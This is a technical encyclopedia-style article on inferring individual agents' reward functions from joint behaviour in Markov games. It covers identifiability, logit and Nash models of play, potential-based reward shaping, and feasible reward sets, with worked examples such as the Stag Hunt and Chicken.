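# Identifying individual agents' rewards from joint behaviour in Markov games

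## Markov games and the question of what behaviour reveals about rewards

Identifying individual agents' rewards from joint behaviour is a problem in machine learning and in the econometrics of games. An observer watches several agents act in a shared environment and tries to infer each one's reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Economists face the problem when they infer a firm's profits from its decisions to enter markets that its rivals may also enter. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, illustrate it with a ranger patrol that has to learn what a poacher wants. In such cases an agent's best action depends on what the others do, so the observer sees only how it behaves alongside those particular agents.

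### The Markov game

In a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, several agents act at once in each state, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley introduced the model in 1953 and proved that two players with exactly opposed interests have stationary strategies from which neither gains by deviating. Fink extended this result to many players with arbitrary rewards, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

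Agent i receives reward r_i(s,a,b) in state s when it plays action a and the other agents play b, where b lists one action for each of them. The transition law P(s'|s,a,b) gives the probability that the next state is s'. Agent i's policy pi_i(a|s) gives the probability that it plays a in state s. The agents choose their actions simultaneously and randomise independently.

Agent i cares about its discounted return, the sum of its rewards over time with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by gamma^t, where the discount factor gamma lies between 0 and 1. Its value function V_i(s) is the return it can expect from state s when everyone follows the given policies. The action-value function is the same expectation once the first joint action is settled:

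Q_i(s,a,b) = r_i(s,a,b) + gamma Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) V_i(s')

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives an example in which two states alternate whatever the agents do and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. Under a certain pair of policies, one agent expects to lose 0.3 at each visit to the first state and gain 1.75 at each visit to the second. Solving the two value equations gives 6.711 for the first state and 7.789 for the second. The losing state is worth nearly as much as the winning one because the winning one always follows. Choices respond to present reward and future value together, and an observer sees only the combined effect, as Liu and Lin (2026) stress in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* for firms deciding whether to enter a market. Potential-based shaping changes the reward by moving some of it between present reward and future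 value, which leaves every incentive unchanged.

The observer has the joint trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of states and all agents' actions, without rewards. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that the observer cannot ask the agents for further interactions, as is usually the case for someone reading a log.

The running example is a small game in which two agents each pick Left or Right. Agent 1 gets a higher reward when the picks match. Agent 2 is either cooperative, with the same reward as agent 1, or hostile, with the negative of agent 1's reward.

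| Picks | Agent 1 | Agent 2, cooperative | Agent 2, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Left or both Right | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| One Left, one Right | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The game has only one state, so the agents' actions don't affect the future and only immediate rewards matter to their choices. With the hostile agent 2, this is matching pennies.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Before the inverse problem had this name, Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal control policies determine the coefficients of a quadratic cost. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this history through the economics of the 1970s. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement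 learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for the machine-learning version and named degeneracy as the key issue, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. That set always includes the constant reward, because an agent that receives the same amount whatever it does loses nothing by any choice, so every policy is optimal. Similarly, if every agent in a game has a constant reward, any joint behaviour is an equilibrium. More data cannot rule out the constant reward so long as the only assumption is that agents do as well as they can.

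Someone who only wants to imitate the agents could ignore this. But the reward matters for predicting behaviour under changed conditions. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting from past patterns, which holds that those patterns break down because agents re-optimise when their circumstances change. In a Markov game, the other agents are part of those circumstances, so a reward that perfectly explains an agent's behaviour with one teammate may mispredict it with another.

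### Identification and estimation

A record of behaviour may be too short to infer an agent's reward from, which is a problem of estimation. It may also be of a kind that would not determine the reward at any length, which is a problem of identification.

For a single agent, Cao and colleagues separate estimating the policy and transition law from inferring the reward. The number of times the agent takes action a in state s, divided by the number of visits to s, converges to the agent's probability of taking a in s as the record grows, provided that play keeps returning to every state. Counting which states follow each action in each state gives the transition law in the same way. With several agents, the counts run over joint actions. If the agents never play some joint action, the record doesn't show where it leads, and the observer must know that part of the transition law from another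 source. Otherwise, an endless record yields all the policies and the whole transition law. The record contains no rewards, so the identification question is what can be inferred about them from the policies and the transition law.

Rewards are observationally equivalent when, under the assumed model of play, they are consistent with exactly the same distribution of joint trajectories. A reward is identified up to a constant when unlimited data of the stated kind determine it except for one number added everywhere, which affects no choice. The rewards in the running example are far from identified in this sense, because the cooperative and hostile versions can produce the same record of play. In that case, an observer with unlimited data would know the frequency of every move but not whether agent 2 was helping agent 1 or working against it.

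The practical harm can also be permanent. Bergerault and colleagues consider a leader who commits to a policy, a follower who responds to it, and a learner who must infer the follower's reward and then choose a good policy for the leader. They construct games in which a learner who sees only one fixed pair of policies, however large the sample, cannot guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss falls below a certain positive constant.

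Even an identified reward may be practically impossible to estimate; as Liu and Lin put it, "Identified is not the same as measured." Suppose an analyst observes a firm against rivals that enter a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The differences between these three policies may let the analyst solve for payoffs that a single rival policy would leave undetermined. But the solution divides small differences in the firm's behaviour by small differences in the rivals', which magnifies sampling error. In the mildest case, where the payoff depends on each rival separately, narrowing the spread between rival policies tenfold requires about a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

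The problem is severe in their airline data. American and Southwest both appear in 2,204 route-quarters, and Southwest is active in 95.4 percent of them, so American faces little variation in whether Southwest is active. Some features of the payoff that depend on the rival pass the algebraic test for identification, but even the most precisely estimated of these has an interval 52.7 logit (log-odds) units wide, while observed behaviour spans only 8.9.

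### One agent's problem when the others are fixed

Much of the theory for several agents rests on a reduction to one. Suppose the others keep to fixed policies, and write q(b|s) for the probability that together they play b in state s. Agent i has to choose before it sees b, so what counts for its choice is an average over b. Its averaged reward and averaged transitions are

r_i^q(s,a) = Σ_b q(b|s) r_i(s,a,b)

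P^q(s'|s,a) = Σ_b q(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b)

Averaging both sides of the action-value equation with the same weights gives

Q_i^q(s,a) = r_i^q(s,a) + gamma Σ_s' P^q(s'|s,a) V_i(s')

The others' actions no longer appear in the equation, which is now that of a Markov decision process, the standard one-agent model of reinforcement learning. In this model, the other agents are only part of the environment. Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this reduction to extend single-agent results to games. Garrido-Merchán states that a policy is optimal in the reduced problem if and only if it is a best response to the others' policies.

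Suppose agent 2 in the running example picks Left 70 percent of the time. Agent 1's expected reward is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from Left and −0.4 from Right. An agent that didn't care about matching, but valued Left at 0.4 and Right at −0.4, would face the same reduced problem.

The equivalence holds only while the others' policies are fixed. If an opponent has a memory, the equivalence still holds once that memory is added to the state. Against tit-for-tat, for instance, where the opponent copies the agent's last move, it is enough to add that move. If the opponents are still learning, however, q changes over time, and so do the averaged reward and transitions. The framework therefore fits logs of agents in the middle of training poorly, because the observer's frequency counts have no fixed policy to converge to and the agent was never solving one fixed problem.

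### Nash and logit models of play

To infer rewards from policies, an observer has to assume something about how rewards lead to policies. The classical assumption is that the policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent i can increase its value V_i(s) in any state s by switching to another policy pi_i' while the others keep theirs. In the reduced problem, each agent then gives positive probability only to actions with the highest Q_i^q(s,a). The feasible reward set consists of all reward functions under which the observed joint behaviour is an equilibrium.

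Yu and colleagues object that Nash equilibrium assumes agents never take a suboptimal action, which makes it a poor model of people, or of any agent with limited computing power. If an agent errs now and then, an observer who infers rewards under this assumption must conclude that the mistaken action was exactly as good as the usual one.

The main alternative makes better actions more likely without making them certain. An agent plays a logit response when it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value divided by the temperature lambda:

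pi_i(a|s) = exp(Q_i^q(s,a)/lambda) / Σ_a' exp(Q_i^q(s,a')/lambda)

The formula describes noisy choice, and it is also the exact optimum for an agent that receives, on top of its reward, a bonus of lambda times the entropy of its policy (a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability). The value function in Q_i^q then includes the expected future bonuses. Return to agent 1 facing a partner who picks Left 70 percent of the time, with values of 0.4 and −0.4. Garrido-Merchán does this sum for matching pennies: at temperature 1 the agent picks Left with probability 0.690, at temperature 0.2 with probability 0.982, and as the temperature approaches zero it approaches the best response, which is Left every time. (He and Yu and colleagues use the letter lambda for the inverse of the temperature.)

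Under this assumption, a constant reward no longer fits every record of behaviour. It makes all actions equally valuable, so a logit agent with that reward chooses each equally often, and any record with unequal frequencies rules it out.

When every agent plays a logit response to the others, their policies form a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the concept for one-shot games, proved that these equilibria exist, and showed that in the logit case they approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero. Freihaut and Ramponi adopt it for Markov games partly because they take entropy bonuses to make the equilibrium unique, which is not true in general. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) gives examples of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma,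 that have a single Nash equilibrium but several logit equilibria at some temperatures. Having several equilibria matters little when inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, because the logit formula holds at whichever equilibrium the agents are playing. It matters more when forecasting play from a recovered reward.

The rewards inferred from behaviour depend heavily on the assumed model of choice. Suppose an agent picks Left 70 percent of the time and Right otherwise. If it is playing a Nash equilibrium, Left and Right must be worth exactly the same to it, or it would never pick the worse one. Under a logit response with temperature lambda, Left is instead worth more than Right by lambda times the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85 lambda. Observed behaviour alone cannot identify lambda, because doubling both lambda and the rewards leaves every choice probability the same.

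It is also not enough to assume that agents make mistakes of some kind. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium in its general form, which allows error distributions other than the logit, can rationalise any distribution of behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong prior restrictions on the errors. Choice frequencies then place no constraint on payoffs. The inference that Left is worth 0.85 lambda more than Right therefore depends on the logit formula as much as on the agent's behaviour.

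## Potential-based shaping: rewards that differ in every state and imply the same play

Even if the observer knows exactly how the agents turn rewards into choices, the rewards remain ambiguous in any game that unfolds over time. An agent that plans ahead compares total returns, and very different streams of reward can give the same comparisons.

Engineers came across this ambiguity while trying to speed up learning. An agent may have to act for a long time before it receives any reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives the example of a soccer player who is rewarded only after a goal. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but these can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Toryn Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses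 1 per step, receives 100 at its goal and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. Each step forward then gives a net reward of 2 and each step back a net loss of only 1, so the bicycle collects more reward by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes two researchers who saw this in 1998, when their simulated cyclist circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

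The remedy is to charge for the way back whatever the way forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number to each state, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward. For agent i with potential Φ_i, the shaping term is

F_i(s,s') = gamma Φ_i(s') − Φ_i(s)

The reward r_i(s,a,b) does not depend on the next state, so the term enters it as an expectation:

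r_i'(s,a,b) = r_i(s,a,b) + gamma Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) Φ_i(s') − Φ_i(s)

### Why the added rewards cancel

Take any trajectory s_0, s_1, ..., s_T and add up the discounted shaping terms. Step t contributes gamma^(t+1) Φ_i(s_{t+1}), and step t+1 takes the same amount away. Only the two ends survive:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} gamma^t [gamma Φ_i(s_{t+1}) − Φ_i(s_t)] = gamma^T Φ_i(s_T) − Φ_i(s_0)

If play never ends, gamma is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore lowers agent i's return by exactly Φ_i(s_0) on every trajectory from s_0, whatever the agents do. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

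Averaging over trajectories gives, for every joint policy,

V_i'(s) = V_i(s) − Φ_i(s)

Q_i'(s,a,b) = Q_i(s,a,b) − Φ_i(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every policy in a given state by the same amount, so a single agent's optimal policies stay optimal, as Ng and colleagues proved. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state has potential −c/(1 − gamma).

Lu and colleagues extended the result to Markov games with any number of agents and arbitrary rewards. Each agent's potential can be chosen independently. Shaping lowers agent i's value in state s by Φ_i(s) whatever policy the agent follows, so a change of policy that gained nothing before shaping still gains nothing. The original and shaped games therefore have the same equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, independently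 proved that shaping preserves the equilibria. They reduced the problem to the single-agent case by showing that shaping preserves the equilibria if it preserves each agent's best responses to fixed opponents.

Shaping also leaves the quantal response equilibria at a given temperature unchanged. It lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ_i(s). This multiplies each exponential in the logit formula by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The entropy bonuses depend only on the policies, so the shaping terms still telescope.

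Devlin and Kudenko found in experiments that shaping changes how agents explore and can change which equilibrium they reach. They also extended to several agents an earlier proof about Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects it after each step. Given the same experience, a learner with shaped rewards makes the same choices as a learner with unshaped rewards whose initial estimates in each state s are higher by Φ_i(s). This holds for any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values in a state. So even with a log of the agents' learning, an observer who doesn't know an agent's initial estimates cannot tell a shaped reward from different initial estimates.

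### A cooperative agent with a negative reward for success

Let gamma be 0.9, and let a cooperative agent receive a reward of 1 for each step that begins in its team's success state and 0 for every other step. Let the potential be 20 in the success state and 0 in all others. After shaping, the reward for a step that stays in success is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −1, and the reward for entering success rises by 18. A hostile agent's original reward is −1 for each step that begins in success. The table also shows its rewards before and after shaping with a potential of −20 in that state.

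| Step | Cooperative | Cooperative, shaped | Hostile | Hostile, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in success | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Leave success | 1 | −19 | −1 | 19 |
| Enter success | 0 | 18 | 0 | −18 |
| Stay outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward penalises the cooperative agent for every step of its team's success, yet the agent pursues success exactly as before. Staying in success for ever was worth 10, and leaving for good was worth 1. These values are now −10 and −19, so staying is still better by 9. The agent also gains nothing by stepping out and coming back to collect the reward of 18. That round trip yields −19 + 0.9 × 18 = −2.8, whereas staying for those two steps yields −1.9. The round trip is therefore worse by 0.9, as it was under the original reward.

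The sign of a recovered reward in one state doesn't show whether an agent is cooperative. Someone who looked only at the recovered reward for staying in success would get the cooperative agent and the saboteur the wrong way round.

The observer must put recovered rewards in a common form before comparing them. One way is to shape each reward with a potential equal to the agent's own optimal value function. Klassen points out that this makes the best attainable value zero in every state. Each action's reward is then the negative of the value the agent would lose by taking that action once and playing optimally afterwards. If either agent can enter or leave success in one step, the cooperative agent loses 0.9 by leaving success or staying outside, and the hostile agent loses 0.9 by entering or staying in. The shaped and unshaped columns give the same figures. Jenner and colleagues define another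 common form, which needs no optimal policy. It is the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares among all those that differ only by shaping.

### Why the potential depends on the state alone

The proof works because the leftover term, −Φ_i(s_0), is fixed before agent i acts. If the potential also depended on agent i's action, this term would vary with the first action and favour some choices over others. If the potential depended on the other agents' actions, the term for the next state would involve what they do there, and the observer could write it into r_i(s,a,b) only by averaging over their policies. The resulting reward could stop being equivalent to the original if those policies changed.

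Garrido-Merchán uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that adding the other agent's reward, instead of a difference in potentials, can change the equilibrium. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, each gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 5 when only one defects. Cooperating is now better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. He allows that a designer may well want this, but it changes the problem rather than just speeding up its solution.

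Shaping therefore shifts reward over time without changing how much an agent cares about its teammate. In a game with a single state, such as the choice between Left and Right, it only adds a constant to the reward, so something else must explain why the cooperative and hostile agents in that game can be confused with each other.

The potential may change over time. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the sum still telescopes and the Nash equilibria stay the same if the agent evaluates both terms for a state when it occupies that state. The state must then include whatever the potential depends on, such as the time step or a record of past play. The set of equivalent rewards is therefore larger if an observer allows rewards to vary with time.

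### What else a particular game can hide

Potential-based shaping is not necessarily the only source of ambiguity. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change to the reward can lead the agent to a worse policy, unless one assumes something more about the decision process. Lu and colleagues similarly proved that for a term not of the potential form there may exist a transition law and rewards under which the equilibrium changes. Neither result implies that the term changes behaviour in the particular game the observer is watching.

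The counterexample in Lu and colleagues has three states. From the start, player 1 can go straight to the end or take a detour through a middle state, and the other players cannot affect the route. A bonus of 1 is added only for moving from the start to the middle. No potential produces this bonus, because it adds reward for the detour without subtracting any later. If the original rewards are 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, player 1 goes direct without the bonus and takes the detour with it, since 1 is greater than 0.5.

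But if the direct route yields 5, player 1 takes it with or without the bonus. An observer who assumes best responses and sees only this second game cannot tell whether the bonus is part of player 1's reward.

How much two rewards can differ undetected depends on what the observer knows about the dynamics. The original converse assumed no such knowledge, so any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues prove it with partial knowledge, as in a grid world where the agent can move only to neighbouring squares but the walls are unknown. Shaping is still the only added term that is safe in every environment consistent with that knowledge, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. A record of one game fixes a single transition law, so an added term has to be safe only under that law.

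*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises exactly which rewards are consistent with a single agent's policy. If the agent plays optimally and uses every optimal action, a reward is consistent when some value function satisfies two conditions in every state. The reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state must equal the current state's value for each action the agent uses, and must be lower, by any margin, for every other action. The reward of an action the agent avoids can therefore be lowered without limit, which potential-based shaping alone would not allow. If the agent plays logit responses at a given temperature, the policy determines the reward except for shaping and the way an action's reward is spread over its possible next states. The second ambiguity disappears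 for rewards written as r_i(s,a,b), because they do not depend on the next state. With several agents, these results apply to the averaged reward, so anything hidden by the averaging also remains unidentified.

The shaped reward r_i' also depends on the transition law, so it generally stops being equivalent to r_i if the dynamics change. Observations under a second transition law can therefore remove this ambiguity.

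### Games that end

When an agent's return stops after N steps, the shaping terms sum to gamma^N Φ_i(s_N) − Φ_i(s_0). The first term depends on the final state, which the agent's choices influence, so shaping can change those choices. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 gamma and 100 + 10 gamma, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever gamma exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

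A potential on a final state can also change a game's equilibria. In a two-step game that Grześ analyses, the first agent starts by choosing whether to take a safe route, which gives a reward of 9. If it doesn't, the agents receive 10 if they coordinate and lose 10 if they fail to. No equilibrium leads to the loss, because the first agent could take the safe route instead. A large enough potential on the losing final state creates an equilibrium that leads there.

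The proof holds again if the potential is zero wherever the return ends. Lu and colleagues included this condition without explaining it. In the success example, an agent whose episode ends after three steps in success then receives −1, −1 and −19, for a return of −17.29, exactly 20 below the original 2.71. A common nonzero potential at every final state is also harmless if there is no discounting. With discounting, the change in return would depend on when the episode ended, since gamma^N shrinks as N grows.

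This makes finite-horizon data slightly more informative, because the observer can rule out potentials that differ between final states. A final state here is one where the agent's return ends, which may be later than the end of the recording. If the agents expected to play on after the recording stopped, the last recorded state can have any potential.

### Rescaling, and why temperature matters

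Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive constant also leaves its optimal policies unchanged, because it scales every return equally. A negative constant would reverse every preference. Ng and colleagues note that utility theory has long recognised this freedom to rescale rewards. In a Markov game each agent can have its own constant, because the conditions for a Nash equilibrium do not compare one agent's returns with another's. So if one agent's recovered rewards run up to 100 and its teammate's only up to 1, the first does not necessarily care more about the outcome.

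Under logit play, rescaling an agent's rewards changes its behaviour unless the temperature changes by the same factor. At temperature 1, doubling agent 1's rewards raises its probability of picking Left from 0.690 to 0.832 against the partner who picks Left 70 percent of the time. Doubling the temperature as well returns the probability to 0.690. The same holds over many steps, because the entropy bonus is proportional to the temperature and so doubles along with the rewards.

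Doubling all of an agent's rewards changes its choices in exactly the same way as halving its temperature, lambda. An observer who knows lambda can therefore fix the scale of the agent's rewards. If the observer instead sets lambda to 1 without knowing its true value, the rewards are measured in a unit that may differ between agents.

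## What a Nash equilibrium reveals: inequalities against one set of opponents

Shaping and rescaling change an agent's reward without changing its best response to any opponents. An observer who assumes only that the agents play a Nash equilibrium faces much more ambiguity, because many rewards give the same best response to the opponents the agent faced but different best responses to others.

### The feasible reward set

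Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set by carrying over a definition from the single-agent problem. Write pi_i for agent i's observed policy and pi_-i for the observed policies of everyone else. A collection of rewards, one for each agent, is feasible if for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy pi_i'

V_i(s; pi_i, pi_-i) ≥ V_i(s; pi_i', pi_-i)

The other agents' policies are the same on both sides, so the condition tests agent i only against what the others actually do.

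With the policies fixed, values are linear in rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities. Adding two of an agent's feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible reward. No inequality relates one agent's reward to another's, even when the agents are teammates, so the observer can work out each agent's feasible rewards separately.

The set has a simple explicit form when the equilibrium is pure, meaning that each agent always takes the same action in a given state. Let b* be what the others do in state s. A reward for agent i is feasible exactly when some function V_i of the state and some numbers A_i(s,a) ≥ 0 satisfy

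r_i(s,a,b*) = V_i(s) − gamma Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b*) V_i(s') − A_i(s,a)

with A_i(s,a) = 0 for the action that agent i itself takes. For any b other than b*, r_i(s,a,b) can be any number at all.

The part of the formula that contains V_i is the shaping term for the potential −V_i, and on its own it would make agent i indifferent between all its actions. The observer can choose V_i freely, which is the ambiguity described in the previous section. A_i(s,a) is what the agent would lose by taking action a once and then returning to its usual policy. As with a single agent, this loss can be zero or arbitrarily large.

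Freihaut and Ramponi give a stricter formula that omits A_i whenever the other agents depart from b*. This would fix the rewards in those cases once V_i is chosen. Their definition does not require this, and their worked example leaves those rewards free.

The free rewards quickly outnumber the constrained ones. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. For any one agent, the other four all play their observed actions in only 4 of these, and the equilibrium does not constrain the agent's rewards for the remaining 1,020.

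If the other agents randomise, the equilibrium conditions involve more of an agent's rewards, but only through the reward averaged over the others' actions. The conditions do not constrain the agent's rewards against actions that the others never play.

### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting stag together. They get something if both hunt hare and, in the version used here, nothing if they split up. Suppose an observer always sees both hunt stag. With each agent's own action written first, a reward is feasible if

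r_1(Stag, Stag) ≥ r_1(Hare, Stag)

r_2(Stag, Stag) ≥ r_2(Hare, Stag)

Neither inequality involves a partner who hunts hare. The table shows the true game, with the payoffs Freihaut and Ramponi use, and two of their examples of feasible payoffs. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | True game | Fit 1 | Fit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
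| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure equilibria | Both Stag; both Hare | Both Stag | Every pair except both Hare |

In the true game, each hunter wants to do whatever the other does. In fit 1, stag is better whatever the partner does, so this motive disappears, along with the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. In fit 2, an agent loses nothing by switching to hare while its partner hunts stag, but the outcome is very bad if both switch. This makes the two mismatched outcomes equilibria, unlike in the true game.

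All three games fit the record perfectly, but they do not all predict the same behaviour with a new partner. If agent 1 is paired with someone who always hunts hare, its true reward leads it to hunt hare too, earning 1 instead of 0. Under either fitted reward, it would keep hunting stag.

### New equilibria under a fitted reward

Engineers often recover rewards to train new agents on them, possibly in a changed environment. In the setting of Proposition 3.4 of Freihaut and Ramponi, one algorithm picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, and another finds an equilibrium of the game with that reward. The proposition states that in some games the resulting policies have an exploitability of order 1/(1 − gamma) under the true rewards, even if the observer knows the original policies and the transition law exactly. Exploitability is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its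 policy alone. When rewards are bounded, exploitability cannot exceed this order because total returns cannot exceed it either.

The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose X or Y once, and their pair of choices determines the state they stay in permanently. Both agents want to match, but agent 1 prefers to match on X and agent 2 on Y. The observer sees both choose X. The table lists agent 1's first-step reward before agent 2's. At every later step, both agents receive the same reward.

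| Agent 1, agent 2 | True, first step | True, each later step | Fitted, first step | Fitted, each later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| X, Y | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| Y, X | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Y, Y | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 1 on every later step is worth 9 at the start. Under the fitted reward, each agent gets 2 + 9 = 11 when both choose X, and an agent that switches alone still gets 11. The observed behaviour is therefore an equilibrium, as feasibility requires.

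But X, Y is now an equilibrium too. Agent 2 gets 11 whether or not it switches. Agent 1 gets −1 + 9 = 8 and would get −2 − 9 = −11 by switching. Under the true reward, both agents get nothing for ever in this outcome, and either could gain 2 + 9 = 11 by switching. The other mismatch, Y, X, is also a new equilibrium, with an exploitability of 12. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 11 and 12 become 101 and 102.

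The proposition is worded as if it applied to every non-constant choice of reward, but the proof gives only one bad choice. An algorithm that picked the true reward would do no harm. The proof does show that even a perfect fit to the observed equilibrium guarantees nothing about the other equilibria of the fitted game.

The example also depends on exact ties. If the observer required each agent to strictly prefer its observed action, neither mismatch could be an equilibrium, because the agent that had departed from X would gain by going back. But this requirement is enough only because each agent has just two actions. If each had a third action, Z, the outcome in which agent 1 plays Y and agent 2 plays Z could still be an equilibrium. Whether it is depends on agent 1's rewards against Z and agent 2's rewards against Y, and the observed behaviour constrains neither, however strongly each agent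 prefers X when the other plays X.

Freihaut and Ramponi also tested for the problem numerically in this game. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they fitted a reward to one Nash equilibrium, compared the equilibria of the fitted game with the original ones, picked an equilibrium at random and computed its exploitability under the true reward. The fitted rewards created new equilibria that were exploitable in the original game. The paper plots the average number of new equilibria and the average exploitability but doesn't give the numerical values. Both averages depend on how the fitting algorithm chooses among feasible rewards, which the paper doesn't specify, so the experiment shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

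In another of their experiments, two agents crossed a three-by-three grid to separate goals. The researchers compared rewards recovered from this behaviour with behavioural cloning, which copies the policies. To choose a reward, they drew one at random and found a nearby feasible reward that separated the observed actions from the alternatives by the widest margin. Cloning sometimes did better in the original grid when data were scarce. After the researchers added an obstacle, however, the cloned agent 1 never reached its goal, while agents trained on the recovered rewards did better, especially with more samples. A feasible reward can therefore transfer to new dynamics in a simple game, at least with a sensible rule for choosing it.

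### Whether fitted rewards preserve the strategic structure

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already encountered this difficulty with individual fitted rewards. Their method solves a single-agent problem for each agent while holding the others at their observed policies, which avoids the computationally intensive search for equilibria. They proved that if the single-agent method reproduces each agent's returns to within a small error, the observed behaviour is an equilibrium of the fitted rewards to within the same error.

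A stronger result holds for one-shot games. The policies learned from the fitted rewards are nearly as close to equilibrium as the observed ones, under any rewards in the class considered, including the true rewards. With N agents and a single-agent error of ε, the shortfall is at most 2Nε. This is a guarantee for imitation, but it covers only the case where all the agents learn from the fitted rewards together.

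A reward fitted in this way depends only on the agent's own action. Fu and colleagues point out that in a one-shot game, the method in effect recovers a single row of the agent's payoff table, or a weighted combination of rows, that matches what the opponents did. It does not recover how the agent's preferences would change if the opponents acted differently.

They demonstrated the consequence in Chicken, where two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. They fitted rewards to the equilibrium in which one particular driver swerves and the other goes straight. The swerving driver's fitted reward was 0.255 for swerving, whatever the other did. The fitted reward of the driver who went straight was 0.267 for going straight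 and −0.233 for swerving.

Under the fitted rewards, both drivers get what they want at the observed outcome, so the method has turned a game of conflicting interests into what Fu and colleagues call a cooperative one. If the other driver began to swerve, the first driver would go straight under the true reward, earning 1 instead of 0, but would still swerve under the fitted reward.

Reproducing behaviour well is not evidence against this. Fu and colleagues also tested their method in Keep-Away, in which an agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They measured regret under the true rewards, meaning how much an agent could gain by changing only its own policy. Over 10 runs, the larger of the two agents' regrets averaged 0.067 for policies trained on the fitted rewards, against 0.011 for the original agents and 41.3 for random play. Behavioural cloning, which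 recovers no reward, achieved 0.032.

They therefore propose a stricter test, which they call player-agnostic rationality. Whatever policy the opponents adopt, the agent's best possible return under the fitted reward must be close to its best possible return under the true reward. The Chicken reward fails this test. They suggest two ways to find a reward that passes. One is to watch the same agent play against different opponents, and the other is to restrict the rewards to a family that equilibrium behaviour can identify, as in some auctions.

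### Requiring consistency with every equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi propose another remedy, admitting only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, this adds the condition that hunting hare is at least as good as hunting stag when the partner hunts hare. Both fitted games in the table violate this condition.

The true game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag a quarter of the time. An agent facing such a partner is indifferent, so

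(1/4)[r_1(Stag, Stag) − r_1(Hare, Stag)] = (3/4)[r_1(Hare, Hare) − r_1(Stag, Hare)]

Agent 1 must therefore gain three times as much by matching a partner who hunts stag as by matching one who hunts hare, which is also the ratio in the true game. Together, the three equilibria determine agent 1's best response to every possible partner, unless agent 1 is indifferent to everything. The constant reward still passes this test because the definition requires the original equilibria to remain but allows new ones.

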